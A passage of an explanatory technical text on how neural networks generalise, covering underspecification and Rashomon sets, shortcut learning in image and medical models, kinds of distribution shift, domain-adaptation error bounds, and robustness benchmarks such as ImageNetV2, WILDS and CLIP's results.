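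So the seed greatly affected how strongly a model relied on word overlap, but nearly all the models relied on it. Average accuracy was 96% when the correct answer agreed with the shortcut and 28% when it didn't. No model scored above 4% on one type of pair, which used passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers".

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, points where any small change to the parameters increases the loss, and that training is about equally likely to end in any of them. Later work is consistent with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and co-authors that models which handled word order relatively well and models which relied on overlap lie in separate basins of the loss. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger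 BERT and also varied the pretraining seed, which made a difference even after fine-tuning. In a related test of 100 such models, the correlation between their guesses about pronouns and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy on the ordinary task stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed sometimes score differently on the held-out test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent difference between runs was luck with a small set of test sentences. For the larger model,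 the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so those runs did differ in quality. Differences between runs on any small stress test may also be mostly luck.

More recent language models may depend less on the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models pretrained from different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. All but the smallest then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. But this agreement was on ordinary text, and the BERT models also agreed on ordinary examples.

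### Rashomon sets

Statisticians knew long before this that different models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes two statisticians whose models of the same data both pass the usual checks but give different pictures of how nature produced the data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He criticized the practice of reading a model's coefficients as facts about the world because the model fitted well.

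The modern definition, as in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), starts from the best model that a procedure can find. Given a class H of models and a tolerance ε, the *Rashomon set* contains every model whose training loss L is at most ε above that of the best one, h*:

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

(This ε is a tolerance for loss, not the ε that limits an attacker's changes to an input.) The eight camel rules that fit all five labels form a Rashomon set with ε = 0. Two models in such a set can have the same error rate and still give different predictions for the same person. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) and other papers call this *predictive multiplicity*. For someone whose parole depends on a risk score, it matters a good deal which model the developers happened to pick.

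Listing every model that fits equally well is generally infeasible. Researchers have done it for some simple kinds of model, including small decision trees and scoring systems. For neural networks, they can only collect samples. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) names several ways to do this, such as changing the random seed, training on resampled data or disturbing the weights.

The Rashomon set tends to be large when the outcomes are noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs of this for specific cases, and a correlation between large Rashomon sets and the existence of simple, accurate models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that for most noisy data in table form, very simple models do about as well as complicated ones. A developer can search the set for a model with another desirable property, such as smaller differences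 between ethnic groups.

The tie in the cow-and-camel collection comes from redundancy, not noise, because the animal and the background carry the same information. Better accuracy does not remove the tie. D'Amour (2021) observes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that image and language models became more accurate by using ever larger classes of functions, which offered more ways to do well on the test, whereas one might have expected increasingly accurate models to converge on nature's own mechanism.

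Breiman's partial remedy was to average many good models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. But D'Amour compares this to averaging contradictory theories of cause and effect, which rarely gives the right theory. In his group's experiments, the average sometimes did worse on stress tests than the best single model in it. Even with averaging, someone still has to say which behaviour they want and test for it.

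### How a training procedure settles a tie

A small calculation shows how the procedure can make a choice that the data leave open. Describe each picture by two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, and suppose that the background signal is three times as strong. A cow on grass is then (1, 3) and a camel on sand (−1, −3). The model multiplies the numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, aiming for 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Every pair of weights with

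w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

fits both pictures perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only the animal, and (0, 1/3) only the background.

In this example, gradient descent, the basic method for lowering a loss, changes each weight in proportion to its feature. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 3 and end at 0.1 and 0.3, so the background supplies nine-tenths of the output. A cow on sand, (1, −3), gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which the model classifies as a camel. An optimiser that moves both weights by equal steps would end with both at 0.25 and give the same cow −0.5. If the weights start at (1, 0), however, they already fit the data, so training doesn't change them and the model classifies the cow correctly.

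In linear models like this one, gradient descent started from zero always finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data. This preference doesn't guarantee that two trained networks will behave alike. D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks with a random, fixed first layer and a second layer trained in this way. Two such networks with different first layers had the same error on the training distribution. Yet for each network, some small shift of all the inputs tripled its error and hardly affected the other's.

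Deep networks are harder to analyse, and researchers disagree about how much the optimiser determines which of the functions that fit the training data a network learns. Mingard and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, compared the probability that ordinary training returns a particular function with the probability that a network with random parameters computes it, given that the network fits the training data. They had to approximate the second probability. The two were strongly correlated over many orders of magnitude, which suggests that training mostly finds functions that many parameter settings produce.

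Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this more directly by drawing parameters at random until a network happened to fit all its training examples. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. The method is so slow that it works only for very small training sets. Peleg and Hein (2024) made a similar comparison and found that the optimiser mattered more. In their experiments, wider networks generalised better because of gradient descent, but deeper networks generalised worse whether they were trained by gradient descent or drawn at random.

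This evidence gives some support to Hubinger's assumption that training resembles a random draw of parameter settings, at least for small problems and for accuracy on data similar to the training data.

A network's architecture can also affect which rule it learns. In an earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that two grammatical rules explained equally well. In some types, almost every copy learned the same rule, while in others some copies mostly followed one rule and some mostly followed the other.

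### Texture and shape

The best-known preference of image networks is for texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and their co-authors (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up their answer from small patches of the picture. They used an image-editing method called style transfer to make pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. One CNN, ResNet-50, gave this picture a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Its next choices were an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan.

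*Shape bias* is the share of shape-matching answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 96% and the ResNet-50 scored 22%. The researchers then trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, in which each picture has the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%. This suggests that the architecture could learn to use shape, but that texture was mostly enough to predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

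Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) traced part of the texture bias to the random cropping of pictures, a routine training step that often cuts off an object's outline. Distorting colours and adding blur during training made networks rely more on shape. Larger scale also increased shape bias. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier and measured a shape bias of 99%, slightly higher than people's. Models that combine vision with language fall between the earlier networks and people. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) shifted one such model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the question.

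The measure itself has also been criticised because it ignores every answer that matches neither cue and forces a choice between cues that rarely conflict in photographs. Burgert and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead. They concluded that CNNs mostly rely on *local* shape, such as the outline of a small part, and that the reliance differs by field, with colour more important in medical images and texture in satellite images. On either account, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs doesn't recognise a cat mainly by its overall outline. But the strong texture bias found in 2018 was a property of certain networks and training methods, not of neural networks in general.

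### The simplest feature that works

Networks may rely on texture because they can extract it from small patches. Shah and colleagues (2020) tested a more extreme contrast between an easy feature and a hard one in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. In one class, the digit was always a zero and the photograph always showed a car; in the other, the digit was a one and the photograph showed a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks classified new images of this kind almost perfectly.

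The researchers then gave each image a randomly chosen digit, and accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Randomising the photographs instead made almost no difference. The networks had not used the photographs, although the same kinds of network can learn to tell cars from trucks when there is no easier cue. Averaging several of these networks did not help, since they all used the digit.

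In real pictures, the choice is seldom so clean, and the bias is often less complete. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks trained on pictures with misleading backgrounds had still learned to represent the main object well, but their final layer gave the background too much weight.

Work on prostate cancer shows a more complicated case, in which the easy feature is medically meaningful. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of image of the same tissue. One was a colour photograph of the tissue after staining with the usual purple and pink dyes. The other recorded how much infrared light the tissue absorbed in ten wavelength bands, which reveals something about its chemistry. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to detect tumours in small tiles of each kind, using different patients for training and testing.

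| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% | 0.908 |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% | 0.830 |
| Infrared, converted to look stained | 89.5% | 83.2% | 0.894 |

The *AUC* is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The 95% intervals for stained and infrared images overlap slightly for test accuracy but not for the AUC.

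The last row suggests that the infrared images contained enough information. A second network converted them into imitation stained images, and a classifier trained on these did nearly as well as one trained on real ones. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the converting network had learned from real stained images and so added some information about which features matter.

The infrared classifiers hardly used the spatial structure of the tissue. Oh and colleagues replaced each tile with its average colour or spectrum, which removes everything a pathologist would recognise, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained tissue but by less than half a point on infrared, where the retrained networks gave the same answer as the original ones on 84% of the tiles. When the researchers distorted one visual cue at a time, the spectrum accounted for 79% of the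 infrared networks' response and texture for 1%.

Their explanation is that networks first learn the average spectrum, an easy feature that alone gave 82.6% accuracy in training and 76.0% on the test. Once this feature fits most of the examples, too little loss remains to push the networks much towards learning the shapes of glands and cells. Colour in stained tissue is much less informative, so networks trained on stained tissue have to learn more. An experiment with single infrared bands supports this account. The more useful a band's average value was for detecting tumours, the less the network trained on that band used fine detail. Compressing the ten bands into three did not help, which counts against the idea that ten were too many.

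The failure persisted in three more recent architectures, which reached accuracies of 77.3% to 78.9%. Most of the established methods for discouraging shortcuts added 2 to 4 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% intervals extend 5 points or more either way. Some of these methods suppress whatever feature the network learns first, and here that feature carries real information about cancer. Adding the converted images as a second input worked much better, raising accuracy to 84.7%. The evidence comes from one organ and one type of microscope, and the proposed mechanism rests largely on correlations. The researchers could recognise an accuracy of 76% as a failure only because they had stained images of the same tissue.

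### Hospitals, ink and tanks

People often illustrate shortcuts with a story about the US Army that has no traceable source. Researchers supposedly trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, and it worked perfectly until someone noticed that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story, which disagree about the decade, the country and even which pictures were the sunny ones, and found no documented experiment behind them.

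D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues (2019) of a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. They call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. The ink may reflect things that a doctor knew and the photograph doesn't show, so a model must use it to get the best possible score on the held-out test. A tie-breaking preference for the intended rule would not prevent this failure, because a rule that ignores the ink would score worse than one that uses it.

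In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied a structural failure of this kind using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% of those from the Indiana University network. A neural network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

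Part of the high first score came from differences between the hospitals, not from the lungs. A separate network could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Simply rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the network highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place metal markers. The researchers also varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. A larger difference improved the score on the combined test but not in Indiana.

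Zech's team found no significant drop in performance in two of the five comparisons between a model's own hospitals and an outside one. The network also reached an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, so it had learned something about pneumonia as well as about hospitals.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so an image's source perfectly predicted its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. It had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images and about 0.70 on images from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Training on a second set, with infected and uninfected patients from the same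 region of Spain, improved the result at outside hospitals only slightly. The two groups still came from different collections, which the networks could still tell apart.

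## How accuracy changes when the data change

Several things changed at once when the chest X-ray networks were used at an outside hospital, including the machines and the share of patients with pneumonia. To separate such changes, researchers write the data distribution as a joint probability P(x, y) of inputs and labels and ask which part of it has changed.

### Kinds of shift

The joint probability splits into two factors in either of two ways:

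P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y)

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) sorts shifts by which part of the data distribution changes and which stays fixed. These parts include P(y given x), the probability of each label for a particular input, and P(x given y), the distribution of inputs within one category.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
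|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A wildlife camera starts to record raccoons by day as well as by night |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | An epidemic makes a disease more common, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Possibly P(x) | A new user of a spam filter wants the newsletters that earlier users marked as spam |
| Subpopulation shift | The mix of groups | The relation between inputs and labels within each group | A speech recogniser gets more callers with an accent that was rare in training |

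In a 2024 lecture, Beery described a model that did much worse on raccoons photographed in daylight than on those photographed at night. Her training pictures included some daytime raccoons, but most were taken at night.

Label shift can do more damage than it seems. Suppose a test gives the right result for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. If half of those tested are sick, a positive result is correct 90% of the time. If only 1% are sick, it is correct about 8% of the time, even though the test and the symptoms have not changed.

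The name for a shift also depends on how we describe the input. When cows appear on beaches, the distribution of whole pictures changes but the correct label for each picture doesn't, so this is covariate shift. It is also subpopulation shift, because the mix of four groups (each animal on each background) changes. For a model that uses only the background, it is concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given sand rises.

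### A shortcut that beats the intended rule

In the original cow-and-camel collection, the animal and the background predicted the label equally well. Suppose instead that the background matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures. A rule based on shape is right for 92% of pictures, in this collection and everywhere else, and wrong for the rest because some animals are far away or half hidden.

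Both rules now make some errors, so neither is a consistent function. The background rule has the lower error rate, 5% against 8%, so a procedure that minimises training error tends to select it. More data of the same kind make this more certain. If the two rules err independently, the background rule has a better than 99% chance of making fewer errors on 1,000 training pictures.

A learner that uses both cues does no better than the background rule alone. When the rules disagree about a picture, the background is right 62% of the time, so the learner is most accurate if it always follows the background, which gives the same answers as that rule.

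| Pictures in which the background matches the animal | Accuracy of background rule | Accuracy of shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training and held-out test) | 95% | 92% |
| 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% |

A developer who compares the two rules on a held-out test will also pick the background rule. A preference for shape would prevent this only if it outweighed the background rule's three-point advantage in accuracy. The surgical ink in the skin-cancer pictures led to the same kind of failure.

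### What a guarantee has to assume

Developers would like to know in advance how far accuracy can fall. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a model trained on a *source* distribution and used on a *target* distribution, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. For any rule h in a class H of rules with two possible answers,

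target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The term ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of rules in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof compares h with that best joint rule, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source, which is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

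In the cow-and-camel example, suppose H contains only the background and shape rules, and the match falls to 5%. The two rules disagree on 12.2% of the source pictures and 87.8% of the target pictures, so ½d is 75.6 points. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, 8% on the source plus 8% on the target, so λ is 16 points.

| Rule | Source error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
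|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 96.6% | 95% |
| Shape | 8% | 99.6% | 8% |

The bound is correct for both rules and nearly exact for the first, but it gives a worse guarantee for the rule that works. Ordinary training lowers only the source error, which doesn't show which cue a model relies on. The divergence term doesn't depend on h. It reflects the worst pair of rules in the class, so it doesn't show whether a particular model uses the features that changed.

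For a flexible class, the divergence can be so large that the bound is useless. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate this type of divergence without target labels by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. A more accurate classifier indicates a greater divergence. The network that distinguished two hospitals' X-rays almost perfectly would put ½d close to its maximum of 1 and the bound close to or above 100%, yet Zech's team did not always find a significant drop in performance at an outside hospital.

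The λ term is the hardest to check, because measuring it requires labels from the target. In the spam example, λ is small if the new user roughly agrees with the others about what spam is. If they disagree, no single filter works for both, however similar their email looks. Zhao adds that making source and target look alike can reduce the divergence while increasing λ, by removing information that the label depends on.

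### Small shifts and impossible ones

Error can rise sharply even when the inputs barely shift, if the labels also change. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, every label is 0, and the model always answers 0, so its error is zero. In the target data, the inputs move by at most some distance ρ, which can be arbitrarily small, and every label becomes 1. The model still answers 0, so its error is now 100%.

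The example is less surprising than it sounds, because the change is small only in the inputs. The labels have all flipped, so this is an extreme concept shift, as the paper acknowledges. But a small change in the inputs can be just as harmful when the labelling rule stays fixed. Suppose a model that sorts people into minors and adults always answers "minor". For a group of people who all turn 18 tomorrow, its error rate will rise from 0% today to 100% tomorrow, although their ages will change by only one day and the definition of an adult will stay the same.

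This second example also shows a gap in Gokavarapu and colleagues' guarantee for covariate shift. They bound the rise in risk by ρ times a measure of how quickly the loss can change as the input changes. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure, so the bound would rule out any increase in risk. Their proof compares the loss at two nearby inputs as though both had the same label. The guarantee holds only if labels also change gradually from one input to the next.

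No learning method can guarantee low error under every shift. Suppose no training picture contains snow, but 30% of the target pictures do. Consider two possible worlds with the same training data but opposite correct labels for every snow picture. A learner returns the same rule in both worlds because it gets the same data. Its errors on snow pictures, added over the two worlds, come to 30% of all target pictures, so its error is at least 15% in one of them. Zhao proves the general version of this result. Unlabelled snow pictures would not help, because they are also the same in both worlds. A claim that a method is robust therefore means little unless it specifies which shifts the method can handle.

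Training on exactly the distribution that a model will be tested on is not always best. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) constructs a family of functions that each depend on a secret key. The labels of a few special inputs spell out the key, but random inputs almost never include them. A learner trained on random inputs cannot find the key in a reasonable time, assuming that one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. A learner trained on the special inputs can read the key from their labels and then do well on random inputs. The construction is artificial, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist.

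### Collecting the same test twice

Researchers can measure how much accuracy models lose under shifts that actually occur. The mildest experiment is to build the same test again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original recipe for ImageNet's test pictures as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period to the same website, Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels with nearly the same instructions. They named the resulting set of 10,000 new pictures ImageNetV2.

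Every model was less accurate on the replicated ImageNet test set than on the original, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Chance could account for only about one point either way. On a similar replication of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten categories, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

An obvious suspect was the old test set itself, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. If they had gradually fitted their designs to those particular pictures, newer models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. The opposite happened. On ImageNetV2, accuracy followed the line

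new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so each additional point on the old test went with 1.11 points on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues note that this does not exclude a kind of overfitting that costs every model the same amount.

The researchers found a more likely cause in the selection of pictures. Each picture has a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. The researchers built three versions of the new test from the same pool of pictures, all with correct labels.

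| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures above 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected pictures | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of version moved accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the whole range between the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

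The first version of the replicated dataset was supposed to be as difficult as the original, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, rigged coins that always land heads and fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, those coins will match the rigged ones on this measure, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

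Recht and colleagues had each picture judged by about ten workers, so some confusing pictures from Flickr got high scores by luck. The original ImageNet pictures had already been selected for clarity, so their high scores were more likely to be deserved. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgements per picture and measured average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias from lucky scores, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

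ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that models fail on new pictures of equal difficulty, and better evidence that scores depend on details of data collection that people don't usually consider part of the task. Recht and colleagues also tested people on CIFAR-10 and found no significant difference in average accuracy between the original and new pictures, so on that dataset at least, the new pictures seem to have been harder only for the models.

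### Larger changes

Researchers have also built benchmarks that deliberately change the data. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues (2019) asked workers to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, what viewpoint to take and how to turn the object, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, the networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Borji (2020) objected that many of the photographs contain several objects, and showed that cropping them to the labelled one recovers a substantial part of the loss, though a large gap remains, as it did with the cropped camera-trap pictures.

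ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, consists of the original ImageNet test pictures damaged by computer in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. D'Amour and colleagues used its pixelated and blurred pictures to compare their ResNet-50s. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer networks made fewer errors overall, but that damage added almost as many errors for the ResNets as for AlexNet.

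In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Artificial damage to images is easy to produce, but models that withstood it often had little or no advantage on natural changes.

Beery and others built the WILDS benchmark in response to this kind of problem. She objects that many earlier tests changed only one thing at a time, by rotating digits or pasting birds onto the wrong background, while in the field many things change together. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues described the ten WILDS datasets in 2021. They include satellite pictures from later years, online comments about different groups of people, and tissue samples from different hospitals.

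One of the datasets repeats the camera-trap experiment on a larger scale, with about 200,000 pictures from 323 cameras. A standard network's average accuracy fell from 75.7% at familiar cameras to 71.6% at new ones, but its *macro F1* score fell much further, from 47 to 31. For each species, F1 combines the share of its pictures that the network identifies with the share of the network's identifications that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Most of the loss was therefore in species with few pictures, which contribute little to average accuracy but may be the ones a conservation project cares about.

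Images vary in appearance from camera to camera, and each camera stands in its own small habitat with its own mix of animals, so the shift combines several of the kinds of shift in the table. In a related project on street trees, Beery found that models generalised better between cities with a similar mix of trees.

The tissue samples in WILDS come from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Accuracy fell from 93% on held-out samples from the training hospitals to 70% at a new hospital. Across repeated training runs, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of more than six points.

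### The line and the distance above it

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found with ImageNetV2 also appears with other datasets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between accuracy on the old and new data for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite pictures, wildlife pictures and an artificial task on the position of objects. The relation held for different architectures, settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The Ben-David bound does not predict this regularity, since it only limits how large the error on the new data can be.

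Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Give each network a skill s and each picture a difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty, then the network's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A new test with a different μ and σ changes every network's accuracy. But if one plots the accuracies on a scale that undoes Φ, the networks still lie on a straight line, in the same order. They present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

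The model assumes that one number describes each network and that all networks find the same pictures difficult. The 95/92 example violates this assumption because the two rules fail on different pictures, and the rule that scores better on the old data scores worse on the new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) reports that something similar can happen with real data.

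Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some kinds of artificial damage and for the tissue samples from different hospitals. Repeated training runs also gave widely varying results in these two cases, but the results of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s hardly varied on ObjectNet. A held-out score predicts accuracy on the changed data well when networks trained on the same data all use much the same features, and poorly when they can reach that score in different ways.

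The line also gives researchers a fairer way to judge whether a method helps. A better model usually does better on the new data too, just by moving up the line. Taori and colleagues therefore measure *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy predicted by the line

A line fitted to ordinary models predicts a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. A model with 80% on ImageNet should get 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 68.6%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it beats most other models on both tests. By this measure, most of the special methods that Taori and colleagues tested gave no protection against natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but even with that, most of the accuracy gap remained in 2020.

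### Has scale solved the problem?

The following year, OpenAI's CLIP scored far above the line. Radford and colleagues (2021) trained it to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the best match, so it needs no training pictures from ImageNet. One version had the same accuracy on ImageNet as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

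| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The ImageNetV2 line predicts 64.4% accuracy for a model that scores 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP is 5.7 points above it. The last row exaggerates the difference between the two models, because its pictures were chosen from those that a close relative of the ResNet-101 got wrong. When Radford's team fitted a new final layer to CLIP on ImageNet's training pictures, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine points, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. The extra accuracy seems to have come from patterns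 particular to ImageNet.

CLIP's robustness had several possible causes, because CLIP differed from earlier networks in the size and variety of its data, its use of language, and its loss function. Fang and colleagues (2022) varied these factors separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. To train with language on ImageNet's own images, they recovered the original Flickr captions for several hundred thousand of them. They found that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of the robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. More data doesn't guarantee this benefit. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that training on a mix of several collections of captioned pictures could make a network less robust than training on the best single collection.

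The 95/92 example suggests why diversity would matter more than quantity. Doubling the collection with similar pictures leaves the background rule more accurate than the shape rule. If instead about 7% of the pictures come from a new source in which animals and backgrounds are unrelated, the background rule's overall accuracy falls just below 92%, and shape becomes the better rule. This works only if the model can't recognise which pictures come from the new source, but the networks in the Covid X-ray study could recognise an image's source.

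Diverse data could also help by including pictures similar to the test pictures. The internet is full of sketches and cartoons, so CLIP may have been trained on pictures like those in tests that were new to an ImageNet network. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, until its closest matches to the test pictures were no closer than those in ImageNet's training set. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests, but their overall performance remained high, so close copies of the test pictures do not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

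In their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues went further and removed a whole style. They made one collection of only natural photographs and another of only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on just one style lost a large part of their advantage on the other. The researchers concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

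The two results are compatible because the first kind of pruning still left the model many thousands of sketches that did not closely resemble any in the test, while the second left it no sketches at all. "Illusion" is fair as a warning about what the old benchmarks measure, but it seems too strong for someone who only wants a system that recognises sketches, since training on sketches achieves that. In the terms of the snow example, broad training data shrink the region that training never reached, but they don't show how a model will behave in what remains of it.

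Large models train on web collections that already contain plenty of blurred and compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer presents them with anything new. LAION-C, by Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), is an attempt to test them on unfamiliar images. It uses six distortions that rarely occur online, including pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures and pictures covered with stickers or geometric shapes. The researchers tested a wide range of models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, which accept both text and images, and ran a laboratory experiment with people for comparison.

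Current models had serious difficulty with the distortions, but people also found them hard, and the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants. Previously, people coped with distorted pictures much better than networks did. The new result is evidence against the view that large models succeed only on the kinds of picture they have already seen, at least for distortions that hide or scramble parts of an object.

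Large multimodal models do much worse when a picture contradicts something that is nearly always true. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked leading models of that year to count features like these, which is easy for a person. Across seven types of image, the models' average accuracy was about 17%, and they often gave the usual number instead of the one in the picture. The familiar subject predicts the answer, as the background does in the cow-and-camel example, but it does so in nearly all of the training data rather than 95% of it. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from the altered images, accuracy rose by about 21 points, which suggests that the surroundings had helped to trigger the usual answer.

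## Drones and other vision systems in the field

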